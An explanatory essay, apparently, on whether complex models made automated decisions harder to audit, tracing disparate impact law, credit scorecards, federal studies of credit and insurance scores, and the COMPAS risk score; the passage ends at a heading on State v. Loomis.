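# Did opaque models make deployed AI harder to audit?

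## What the claim says and what an audit needs

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use statistical models to sort people, a practice that goes back to the credit scoring of the 1950s. A model turns facts about a person, such as income or past arrests, into a score or a category. Someone then uses the result to grant or refuse a loan, a job interview, a place in a medical programme or release before trial. The deployed system consists of the model in use, its data, the cut-off between yes and no, and the staff who act on the result.

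An audit is a test of a deployed system against a stated standard by someone other than the people who built it. Companies also check their own systems, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders rarely see the results of these checks and tend not to trust them. Auditability is how far an audit can go in practice, who can carry it out, and what it costs.

Many people believe that machine learning has reduced auditability. Spelled out, the claim has three premises:

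1. Older deployed systems were simple models, meaning that a trained person could read the full calculation and repeat it by hand.
2. This simplicity let outsiders inspect them.
3. Complex models, which have too many interacting parts for anyone to understand by reading, took that ability away.

Most writing on the subject concerns the last premise. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that AI systems can reject qualified applicants for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against workplace discrimination. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, quotes the legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba, who wrote in 2020 that machine learning makes government decisions "more opaque, harder to explain,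 and less attributable to specific causes." Verma and colleagues list lack of explainability as a significant barrier to auditing AI. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged people who use complex models for high-stakes decisions to replace them with readable ones.

The argument depends on its middle premise, which gets far less attention. A points table is a simple model, but nobody outside the company can inspect it if the company keeps it secret. If outsiders never had access to the older models, complex models cannot have taken that access away, though they may cause other problems. Complexity might still matter in a weaker way, as a further obstacle once an auditor has access to the model.

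### Five kinds of model

The simplest form is the scorecard, a table that assigns points to each answer or record and adds them into a score. The points often come from a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a number z, and converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When z is 0 the probability is 50%, and when z is 2 it is about 88%. A weight of 0.69 doubles the odds of the outcome each time its input rises by one unit, whatever the other inputs are, so a person can read the weights one at a time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) reports that FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, builds its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason.

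Boosted trees are harder to read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each new one to the errors the earlier ones left, and adds up their outputs. A single tree is easy to follow, but 500 trees with three questions on each path have up to 4,000 end points. The effect of a late payment may also depend on the applicant's age in one tree and on the size of the debt in forty others.

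A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. Even a small one, with 100 inputs and two layers of 100 units, has about 20,000 weights. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, but the intermediate numbers have no labels, and no designer chose what they stand for. A language model is a neural network that engineers train on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It often has many billions of weights. An employer can give it a résumé, a job description and a written instruction to rate the match. The instruction is then part of the deployed system, and the same résumé may get different ratings on different runs.

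A model's type is an imperfect guide to whether it is simple. Lipton describes a strict test of transparency in which a person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A regression with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree fails that test, while a compact neural network might come closer to passing. So the fact that a system uses a regression does not by itself establish the first premise for that system.

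### Where opacity comes from

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or government withholds a model to protect a trade secret, stop people from gaming it, or avoid scrutiny. The second is lack of technical training, since most people cannot read code or a table of regression weights even when the owner publishes them. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning, which can prevent even an expert with full access from understanding how a model works.

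Only complexity depends on the type of model. A court order can end secrecy, and a hired statistician can make up for a layperson's lack of training, whether the model is a neural network or a points table.

Writers on AI often conflate secrecy with complexity. Abiri attributes an "opacity deficit" to the black-box nature of advanced AI. This deficit includes the reasoning behind single decisions, which may really be impossible to follow, but also general rules and assumptions that stay hidden from the public. A rule can stay hidden simply because its owner keeps it secret, even if it is only five lines long. Verma and colleagues are more careful with the terms. They define transparency as the availability of information about a system, explainability as people's ability to understand how it reaches decisions, and auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation, whether or not the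 system is transparent or explainable. They list complexity as a barrier, but their definition still allows an audit of a model that nobody can understand. How useful such an audit is depends on the standard it applies.

### The legal standard

In the United States that standard is often disparate impact, which means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral as written, regardless of intent. Members of the group share a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination. The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs that only white employees had previously held. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white applicants.

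The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for workers who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, without dissent. A vice president had testified that the company adopted the requirements because it judged they would generally improve the workforce, and nobody at the company had seriously studied whether they predicted performance. Employees who met neither requirement were doing satisfactory work and making progress in the same departments. Under the Court's reading of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer may not keep a practice that shuts out Black workers unless it can show that the practice relates to job performance.

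Everyone involved in *Griggs* knew and understood the rule, which was simpler than any scorecard. The case depended on who failed the requirements and on how well people who didn't meet them did the work.

Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a claim now has three steps. The complaining party must first show that a particular employment practice causes a gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. For Burrows, the question to ask of any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" If the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice or model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap.

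In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a case that rested on raw workforce statistics from an Alaskan salmon cannery and required plaintiffs to identify the particular practice behind a gap. Congress kept that requirement in 1991 but allowed courts to treat elements of a decision process as one practice if they can't be separated for analysis. If a model blends two hundred inputs, a plaintiff may therefore be able to challenge its score as a whole.

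There is now a dispute over how demanding the steps are. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, presumes that selection procedures are job related. It would also require plaintiffs to show, from their first pleading onward, that the practice itself caused the gap. That would put more of the burden of proof on people who have not yet seen the model or the records. The opinion also says that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 federal rules on testing job applicants, are unconstitutional. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders replied that many years of Supreme Court decisions support the statute as written, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

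The statute has not changed. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under it, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out. The EEOC withdrew its separate guidelines on affirmative action in July 2026. Its timetable scheduled the final rescission of the Uniform Guidelines for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review.

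### A scorecard in plain view

Suppose a warehouse company publishes its entire hiring model and interviews everyone who scores 60 or more. The card and figures that follow are invented.

| Item on the application | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma | 20 | 0 |
| Two years of similar work | 25 | 0 |
| No break in employment longer than six months | 15 | 0 |
| Lives within ten miles | 15 | 0 |
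| Passed the safety quiz | 25 | 0 |

An applicant who has the diploma and the experience and passes the quiz gets 70 points and an interview, despite a long commute and a year away from work. A model could hardly be more open than this, but does it disadvantage women?

The table is not enough to settle that. The line on breaks in employment looks suspicious, because women more often stop work to raise children. If 80% of the men who apply and 55% of the women have no long break, women score on average 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points less than men on that line. But if a local factory closed last year and laid off mostly men, the line may not put women at a disadvantage. Women might also make up the difference by doing better on the quiz. Even the average gap in total scores would not be enough, because the company's decision depends on whether each person scores above or below 60, and so on how the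 five answers combine in the people who apply.

The company's files show that it approved 60% of the men for interview and 42% of the women. The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate of the most favoured group, here 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.80, the company would have had to approve 48% of the women.

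The ratio is a crude measure because it ignores both sample size and the absolute gap between the rates. With 50 applicants of each sex, these rates mean 30 approvals against 21, a difference that falls just short of significance on a standard test (z is about 1.8, and the usual threshold is 1.96). With 1,000 of each, the ratio is the same but z is about 8, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. Approval rates of 98% and 80% are also 18 points apart, but their ratio is 0.82, which passes the rule.

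This calculation used only the numbers of applicants and approvals for each sex, not the five lines of the card. The arithmetic would have been the same if a neural network had made the decisions.

A low ratio only gets a claim through the first legal step, and only if the card caused it. To judge the business justification, an auditor has to know whether people who score above 60 do the job better than people who score below. The company has performance records only for the people it hired, so the comparison leaves out the applicants it refused. Duke Power's workforce offered a way around this problem because it included people who had never met the requirements. To look for a less discriminatory alternative, the auditor could delete the line on employment breaks, adjust the cut-off, and rerun the card on the stored applications. With the points and the applications in a spreadsheet, this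 would take an afternoon. With a complex model, the auditor would need a copy, or at least the ability to run it, and might have to retrain it.

A reader could spot some problems from the printed weights alone, without any data about applicants. For example, a line that read "Male: 10 points" would show that the model uses a forbidden input. A list of inputs would show the same thing for a neural network. But a language model that takes in a whole résumé has no such list, and the applicant's name may reveal their sex.

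A wrong sign is also easy to see, such as 25 points for failing the safety quiz. But a weight can look wrong without being a mistake. Lipton gives the example of flu risk and vaccination, where the weight may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Finally, the card exposes arithmetic errors. An applicant with 70 points who is refused for scoring 45 can add up the lines and show that someone left out 25 points.

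Simple models are easier to audit for wrong signs and bad sums because an auditor can look for them by reading the model. In a network of 20,000 weights, the auditor would have to look for the same faults by experiment, changing one input at a time and recording what happens to the output.

### What an auditor has to obtain

The warehouse example already calls on most of what an audit can require. The full list has six items:

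1. The model itself: its points, weights or code, with the cut-off.
2. Query access, the ability to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs. An auditor can then send in two applications that differ in one detail and compare the scores.
3. Records of real decisions, showing who applied, with what answers, and what the company decided. The 60% and the 42% come from here.
4. Later outcomes, such as whether the person hired did the job well, the borrower repaid or the released defendant came back to court.
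5. The protected characteristics of the people in the records. Without them there is one approval rate and no ratio.
6. A legal right to demand the other items from an unwilling owner, and to contest a decision.

Full access, in the usual sense of having the code, the weights or parameters, and the training data, guarantees only the first two. A company could hand over every weight and still withhold its log of the people it rejected. The reverse also happens. An auditor with good decision records but no model can measure a gap precisely and have little idea which input produced it.

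Whether auditors can understand the material they receive is a separate question. The type of model does affect this, but mainly when they are trying to understand the model itself. Records of decisions, outcomes and group membership look the same whatever type of model produced the score. An auditor who has the model can also use it without understanding how it works, by running it on every past application and counting the results.

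How many of the six a person can get depends largely on who is asking. The affected individual knows her own answers, the decision and perhaps the stated reasons, but nothing about the other applicants. She can catch the missing 25 points but cannot compute a ratio. Journalists and academics can pool many people's cases or send in test applications, and publish what they find, as the news organisation ProPublica did with the criminal risk score COMPAS. They usually cannot compel anyone to give them information. An expert for the opposing side in a lawsuit can get the model, the records and the outcomes through the court, often under an order that forbids mentioning them outside the court. Only people with a lawyer and enough early evidence to keep the case alive can use this route.

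Regulators have the widest formal powers, because a statute may let them demand files without suing first. In employment, however, they may soon receive less routine data. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the workforce reports that employers file with it. The best known is the EEO-1, which private employers with at least 100 employees file every year, breaking down their staff by job category, sex, race and national origin. It covers employees but not rejected applicants, so an auditor could not have calculated the warehouse company's ratio from it, but might have used it to choose which warehouse to examine. The agency also plans to drop the rule requiring employers to keep records that allow their selection procedures to be analysed by race, sex and ethnicity. Those records are much closer to what an auditor of hiring software needs. The National Law Review reports that a separate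 duty to keep applicant and workforce data would remain, and that the EEOC still obtains such data in enforcement cases and penalises employers that lack it.

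## Credit scorecards from 1958 to 2007

Credit scoring best supports the view that outsiders could once inspect automated decisions. The early models were tables of points that a clerk could add up, and federal law has regulated credit scoring since the 1970s. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac, the founders of the company now called FICO, built the first commercial system in 1958 for American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers used scoring by the end of the 1970s. Before scoring, loan officers relied on experience and rules of thumb, and two officers could reach different decisions on the same application.

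### How to build a scorecard

To build a scorecard, a developer takes the lender's old files and sorts the accounts into good ones, which customers repaid as agreed, and bad ones. The developer then looks for answers on the application form that are more common in one group than the other. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of Fair Isaac, recounts that the company collected samples of files from credit offices and hired housewives to process them. Montgomery Ward, a retail chain that hired Fair Isaac in 1960, gave Congress an example in the 1970s. If home owners held 90% of the good accounts and only 20% of the bad ones, home ownership would separate the groups well. Sex would be useless if men held 60% of the accounts in both groups.

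A lender can turn these percentages into points. Home owners are 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 times as common among the good accounts as among the bad ones, and non-owners are 0.10 / 0.80 = one-eighth as common. If 20 points represent a doubling of the odds of repayment, owning a home adds 20 × log₂(4.5), or about 43 points, and not owning one subtracts 60. Sex adds 20 × log₂(1) = 0 points.

Adding points in this way works only if the answers are unrelated within each group. Home owners tend to stay longer at one address, so a card that gave full points for both answers would count much of the same information twice. Developers avoid this by fitting all the weights together. *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models* (1981) describes discriminant analysis as the most widely used technique of the time. This technique searches for the weighted sum that best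 separates the good accounts from the bad.

The cut-off is a business decision. If a lender has had ten good accounts for every bad one, the percentages above mean that home owners repay at odds of 45 to 1 and other applicants at 1.25 to 1. If one bad account loses as much as 15 good ones earn, the lender should approve anyone whose odds are at least 15 to 1. An applicant who rents needs other answers that multiply her odds by 12, which takes about 72 points. A lender that wants to grow can lower the cut-off without changing the points, and this may change who gets credit as much as new weights would.

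Montgomery Ward's system eventually had 26 of these cards for different regions, each with about 12 factors. By the company's count, the smallest card allowed 750,000 combinations of answers and the largest 124 billion. The cards were still simple models, because a trained person could score any application by hand. But people could learn little about one card by studying another. Republic Bank of Dallas found that its credit card scorecard did not separate good accounts from bad ones in a different loan product, which amazed a senior vice president.

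### Points for race

In 1975 a Federal Trade Commission official told Congress about a Household Finance scorecard that gave white applicants seven points for their race, applicants of Spanish origin four, and Black applicants none. Household replied that the card had been a short experiment by an outside company, and that it had dropped the card in 1970, before the Justice Department began to investigate. It signed a consent decree agreeing to remove race from its lending decisions, but maintained that the government had no authority over its lending outside real estate.

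Anyone who saw that card would have spotted the problem at once, but Household did not show applicants the card. They could see the box on its form for "N" or "S", meaning Negro or Spanish, but not the points. The facts came out through a federal investigation, after Household had, by its own account, stopped using the card.

Fair Isaac had already tested the idea with Household's data. It built two scorecards for a large segment of the lender's customers, one with race and one without, and got identical results. Robert Sanderson, who worked on the project, told Poon that race predicted repayment if one knew nothing else about the applicant, but added almost nothing once the other answers were known. He was recalling the work more than thirty years later, and it covered only one lender's existing customers, so his account is weak evidence about lending in general. The comparison was possible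 because Household had recorded its customers' race, which lenders would soon be barred from doing for most kinds of credit.

### Equal credit and Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress soon added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

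The scoring industry resisted these limits, arguing that any fact that helps predict repayment is fair to use as long as the lender weighs it together with other facts. When asked at a Senate hearing in 1978, Bill Fair said the law should let lenders consider race, religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin. Congress left the prohibitions in place. The one exception is age, which a scoring system may use if it is statistically sound and does not count age against applicants 62 or older.

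Braunstein (2010), in *Credit scoring*, testimony to Congress by the head of the Board's consumer division, sets out the test of soundness:

1. The system uses data that compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonable period.
2. Its purpose is to measure credit risk for legitimate business reasons, such as reducing losses from bad debts.
3. The developer builds and validates it with accepted statistical methods.
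4. The lender revalidates it periodically by the same standards.

The four conditions don't require anyone to compare approval rates by race or sex, so a lender could meet them all with a model that refused one group far more often than another. The Federal Reserve Board accepted in 2007 that a sound model could have an avoidable disparate impact. A less discriminatory alternative might exist, or a factor might predict repayment mainly because it stands in for group membership. The Board's *Staff paper on issues involved in the Boards request for public comment* (1979) records that it was already asking for public comment in July 1979 on how to apply the anti-discrimination rules to scoring.

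Federal rules also generally barred lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, except on mortgage applications. The ban made it harder for a loan officer to discriminate on purpose, but it also meant that a well-intentioned card issuer with full access to its own model could not calculate an adverse impact ratio from its own files.

Outside critics of the period saw that objective scoring was not necessarily fair. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, Capon (1978) argued that point scoring may be objective and still let creditors discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. In *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, Hsia (1978) took a more favourable view, considering scoring more precise than a loan officer's judgment and arguably more equitable, but thought it raised significant new legal issues.

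### Reasons for a refusal

One of these issues was how to explain a refusal. The Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons, now called an adverse action notice. Fair Isaac and other developers argued that the only accurate reason a lender using a scoring system could give was that the applicant's score was too low. Fortney (2010), in *Keeping Score on Credit Scores*, recalls the dispute from her time as a lawyer for the retailer JC Penney, then one of the country's largest card issuers. Neither Congress nor the Board's staff accepted the argument. By her account, the rules required lenders to identify the four factors that contributed most to the low score.

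The developers had a point, as an invented example shows. An applicant scores 160 on a card with a cut-off of 170.

| Item | Applicant's points | Most points possible | Average applicant | Below the most possible | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 20 | 45 | 24 | 25 | 4 |
| Years in job | 25 | 40 | 36 | 15 | 11 |
| Years at address | 22 | 36 | 24 | 14 | 2 |
| Bank accounts | 28 | 40 | 31 | 12 | 3 |
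| Finance company loans | 30 | 40 | 39 | 10 | 9 |
| Occupation | 35 | 43 | 42 | 8 | 7 |

The four main reasons for the refusal are housing, years in job, years at address and bank accounts if the applicant's points are compared with the most points possible. If they are compared with the average applicant's points, the reasons are years in job, finance company loans, occupation and housing. Both lists are accurate, but they share only housing and years in job. The applicant missed the cut-off by ten points, and the best answer on any one of the first five lines would have got her the loan, so no single line caused the refusal. Taylor (1980), in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, discussed the problem of giving specific reasons for both scoring systems and loan officers' judgments.

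The difficulty of explaining a decision is older than machine learning. It comes from adding up many small effects, and even a six-line points table can produce it. The scorecard's owner can at least see exactly how many points the applicant lost on each answer, while the applicant receives only four phrases without numbers.

Legislators still learned about one contentious factor from the notices, without seeing the formula. In the late 1970s, a code that Fair Isaac had designed to explain refusals caused so much offence that it led to a bill against "credit card redlining", the practice of refusing people because of where they live. The hearing at which Bill Fair defended the use of race was about this bill.

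### The score and the formula

In the 1980s, developers began selling general-purpose credit scores based only on records from credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing histories. Lenders could buy these scores, but the people being scored usually couldn't see them. In 1996 Congress required the bureaus to show consumers everything in their files except credit scores.

Credit scores became less secret in 2000. The online lender E-Loan started showing customers their FICO scores, but Fair Isaac objected and E-Loan lost its supply of credit data. That May, Fair Isaac wrote to Adam Schiff, then a California state senator, about a bill on score disclosure, and told him that thousands of lenders used its scores through the national bureaus (American Banker, *Full text of letter from Fair, Isaac & Co*, 2000). In June it published a list of the factors in its scores, and California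 passed a disclosure law the same year.

Poon traces much of the pressure to the mortgage market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, had adopted the scores in 1995. When buyers were turned down during the housing boom, mortgage brokers told them that FICO was to blame. Fair Isaac then set up a website where people could pay to see their scores, and advertised it during the 2003 Super Bowl. That July, a vice president of Fair Isaac told senators that the company was a leader in improving consumers' financial literacy (St. John, 2003, *Consumer Understanding and Awareness of the Credit Granting Process*).

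Later in 2003, the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act gave consumers the right to obtain their scores from the bureaus. Mortgage lenders that used the scores also had to tell applicants they had done so and give the reasons for the score. BankersOnline, a trade site, attributed the new rules largely to consumers' frustration at being reduced to a number.

None of this revealed the formula, which its owners kept secret. A person who knows her score can check that the lender used the right one and watch it change over time. From the published list she can learn that late payments and debts matter, but not how many points someone with her record would lose for a late payment. Even a thousand people who pooled their scores could not have predicted how the formula would score a thousand others. In 2007 the Federal Reserve Board reported that developers still released "only general information"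 about their models. Scoring was more consistent than the loan officers' judgment it replaced, which the Board also called opaque because it varied from one officer to the next and was hard to reduce to clear guidelines.

### What examiners could see

Government examiners had much better access than the public. Fortney, who ran the Federal Trade Commission's credit division from 1982, says scoring "greatly facilitated" enforcement because her staff could evaluate the criteria a lender actually applied, whereas with loan officers they had to work out the process from general guidelines. She later represented the consumer finance industry, which calls for some caution, but her argument is sound. Her account is good evidence that a written model helps an auditor who has the power to demand it.

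Braunstein describes how the Federal Reserve's examiners used this power. When a bank had built its own model, they checked every factor to see whether it was a prohibited characteristic, might stand in for one, or might have a disparate impact. If a factor looked doubtful, they could evaluate how well it predicted repayment and whether another factor would work instead. They also checked that the bank applied the system consistently to all customers. Examiners had less direct access to scores that a bank bought from another company, including the most widely used ones. If they had questions about those scores, they told the bank to get the information from the developer.

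Fortney also told Congress that the fair lending cases brought by the Commission and the Justice Department over the previous 30 years had not involved credit scoring. She said most of them concerned dealers and loan officers who had discretion over prices. But at least two Justice Department cases from 1999, both of which the banks settled, did involve credit scoring. The department accused Associates National Bank of demanding higher scores from people who applied for a credit card in Spanish. It accused Deposit Guaranty National Bank, in Mississippi, of letting employees override credit scores in ways that hurt Black applicants.

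Fortney's claim holds in a narrower form, because the government did not challenge the points themselves in either case. It alleged discrimination in the cut-off and in how staff used the score. An auditor could have found this from the loan files without knowing any of the weights, but not from the formula alone. Since bank examination reports are confidential, the public usually learned of such findings only when a case reached court.

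### The Federal Reserve builds its own model

Independent researchers rarely had access to either the models or the files. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review* examined the loan-level records of one bank with a custom model. It describes earlier work on scoring in loan decisions as sparse and limited to bureau scores. The 2003 Act therefore ordered the Federal Reserve Board to study whether credit scoring harmed protected groups, and the Federal Trade Commission to do the same for insurance.

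Some people the Federal Reserve Board consulted proposed "disparate impact audits" of the major commercial models. Auditors would examine the factors and weights in each model and the relationship between its scores and loan performance. To do this independently, they would need all the weights and the data the developer had used to build the model. The Board concluded that it could not carry out such audits, citing problems with data. Outside mortgage lending, there was generally no record of applicants' race, ethnicity or sex.

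The Board also considered adding these characteristics to the developers' own samples. But names and Social Security numbers had generally been removed from those samples, so the Board would have had to return to the original sources and re-identify everyone, with legal safeguards. It thought it could do this for one or two models at most. If it used a different sample, it could no longer call the exercise an audit of the actual model.

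The Board decided to build its own model. TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, had supplied the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people as of June 2003 and updated them to December 2004. The Social Security Administration added race or ethnicity, sex, age and national origin through a process that kept the names from the Board. As far as the Board knew, nobody had combined these kinds of data in a large national sample before. The model used the June 2003 records to predict who would fall seriously behind on an account over the next 18 months.

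The Board started with 312 characteristics in the credit records and selected the 19 that best predicted repayment. Following industry practice, it put them into three scorecards: one for people with few accounts, one for people with no serious delinquencies, and one for people with at least one major problem on file. The resulting model predicted repayment about as well as commercial models did.

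The data also included two commercial scores for each person, TransUnion's TransRisk and the bureaus' joint VantageScore. The Board could therefore measure group differences in the output of real commercial models without their formulas. It ranked everyone on a scale from 1 to 100, on which 50 is the middle of the population. The average TransRisk ranks were as follows:

| Group | Average rank |
|---|---|
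| Asian | 54.8 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 54.0 |
| Hispanic | 38.2 |
| Black | 25.6 |
| Under 30 | 34.3 |
| 62 or older | 68.1 |

When the Board allowed for age, sex, marital status, and neighbourhood characteristics such as income, the gap in scores between Black and white people shrank by more than half and the gap between Hispanic and white people by about three-quarters. Within every group, people with higher scores were less likely to default. But at the same score, Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than others on average, while Asian borrowers and recent immigrants did better than their scores predicted. The Board could not fully explain these differences because it had no data on wealth or employment and only a rough estimate of income.

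The Board used its own model to test whether any characteristic was a stand-in for race. One method was to refit the weights using only white people. Race doesn't vary within that group, so a characteristic that was useful only as a proxy for race should have lost its points. The scores hardly changed. The Board concluded that no characteristic in its model was a substantial proxy for race or ethnicity.

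The results for age were more complicated. The card for people with no serious delinquencies included the average age of a person's accounts. Removing this line raised the average rank of people under 30 by 5.4 points and that of recent immigrants by 6.7, which suggests that the line puts young people at a disadvantage. But when the Board refitted the weights using only people aged 40 or older, the length of a person's credit history counted for more, which lowered younger people's scores and raised older people's. The original model had therefore given credit history slightly less weight than an age-neutral model would, which favored young people. Anyone reading the card could have seen that the age of accounts mattered, but finding the direction of the bias required a second model and each person's date of birth.

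The proxy test is narrower than disparate impact law. A characteristic may predict repayment equally well in every group and still exclude far more people from one of them. The legal question would then be whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The Board looked for improvements, but apart from refitting the weights, it mostly added or removed one characteristic at a time. Because the 19 characteristics overlap so much, removing one usually moved a group's average by a point or less. The results therefore don't show whether a different combination would have narrowed the gap.

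The Federal Reserve Board acknowledged that its approach could not support a definitive conclusion about any particular model. Its sample was too small to test the model on people whose records had not been used to build it, and the Board used fewer scorecards than commercial developers typically do. Still, it had linked credit records with data on race, which no outsider had managed before. An audit of a neural network would have required the same link.

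### Insurers choose the data

The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the companion to the Federal Reserve's study, reports that the 15 largest car insurers all used credit records to predict claims, and that most kept their models secret. Some states required insurers to publish their models, but insurers told the commission that most companies used different models in those states to avoid helping competitors elsewhere. ChoicePoint, a company that sold scores to insurers, was an exception and had published several of its models.

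The commission found that the scores predicted claims. Adding them to the other information about drivers raised the average predicted risk of African Americans by 10% and of Hispanics by 4.2%. It lowered that of non-Hispanic whites by 1.6% and of Asians by 4.9%. When the commission controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increases fell to 8.9% and 3.5%. It treated the differences, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, as the effect of scores acting as a proxy for race and ethnicity. The commission tried several ways to build a model that predicted as well with smaller gaps between groups. None worked, but it did not rule out that someone else could build one.

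One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, refused to endorse the report. She objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour* that the insurance industry had chosen which data to hand over. The policy data came from an industry-sponsored study, and some of the companies in that study had declined to share theirs. The commission received records from five insurers, with no labels showing which company each came from. The sample under-represented poor people and minorities, so the staff had to reweight it. It also lacked prior claims and some of the characteristics that insurers had used to place customers in price tiers.

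The commission could have demanded better data. It can order companies to answer questions under oath, and had recently done so with 99 oil companies in an inquiry into petrol prices. Harbour doubted that the small proxy effect was reliable, and suspected that better data might have led to a firmer conclusion about alternative models.

Three of her colleagues, Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), replied in *Study of Insurance Scores Pursuant to Section 215*. They noted that the insurers had eventually given written assurances that the data were reliable, and that a company could face criminal liability for submitting false data. Insurers do not record their customers' race, so they could not have manipulated the data on race, and compulsory orders would not have produced it. The staff had to obtain it from the Social Security Administration, the census and a list of Hispanic surnames. The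 three also pointed to studies in Texas, where the insurance regulator had used its authority to get data directly from companies. Those studies likewise found that people with higher scores cost insurers less, and that African Americans and Hispanics had lower scores on average.

The reply is convincing on deliberate manipulation by race but weaker on accidental bias, because it relies on a written assurance rather than an independent check of how the companies selected their records. The Texas results support the two broad findings, but Majoras and colleagues did not cite them as evidence for the size of the proxy effect, which was one of Harbour's main doubts. A published formula would not have resolved the disagreement, because the commission's data already contained ChoicePoint scores and the commissioners were arguing about which drivers were in the sample.

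In *Dehoyos v. Allstate*, a group of non-white policyholders alleged that the insurer's use of credit scoring made them pay more than white customers. Allstate argued that federal law left the matter to state insurance regulators, but in 2003 a federal appeals court allowed the suit to continue. The parties then settled and Allstate agreed to change its formula, so no court decided whether the old one had discriminated.

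## The COMPAS risk score and its outside audits, 1998 to 2020

Criminal courts also moved from personal judgment to scores. Judicial officers once decided who could go free before trial by making a "best guess" about each defendant's risk, according to *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, a 2010 Florida State University study. Later tools added up points for criminal history, mental illness and similar items. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial descendant of those tools. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it in 1998, and agencies across the United States use it to predict who will reoffend.

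COMPAS became the standard example in debates about fairness in machine learning, but it is not a machine learning model, as Rudin, Wang and Coker note in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). Its developers built it from criminological theory and conventional statistics.

### A formula without its numbers

Northpointe's manuals describe most of the calculation. Some answers come from official records and others from the defendant, who fills in a form or is interviewed. The software combines groups of answers into subscales. For example, Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the four questions behind the criminal involvement subscale, which cover the person's number of arrests, jail terms of 30 days or more, prison sentences and probation sentences. The general risk score uses this subscale together with questions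 about drugs and a subscale on work and education. The violent risk score uses work and education, history of violence, and history of noncompliance, such as new arrests while on probation.

A later edition of the company's guide, which Rudin and colleagues quote, has a formula for the violent score:

violent score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × work and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

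The guide prints every weight as a plain w without giving its value, and it doesn't explain how the answers add up to each subscale. The subscripts here are a reminder that the weights may differ.

The software then turns the result into a rank from 1 to 10 within a comparison group. A score of 4 means about 60% of the group look riskier and 30% look less risky, according to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). Each agency chooses its comparison group, so the same answers can produce a 4 in one county and a 5 in another. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, but agencies can change these cutoffs. Staff can also overrule the result. In *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), Northpointe told agencies to expect this in 8% to 15% of cases.

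The full questionnaire has 137 items, but the violent score depends on at most 26 of them and the two ages. The calculation is the same kind as in Montgomery Ward's credit scorecards, but longer, since those had about 12 factors each. Anyone with the weights could do it by hand. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) also describes the company's separate pretrial scale as a weighted linear combination of risk factors. By its maker's account, COMPAS is a simple model, and outsiders couldn't read it because it was secret.

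### What the court allowed in *State v. Loomis*

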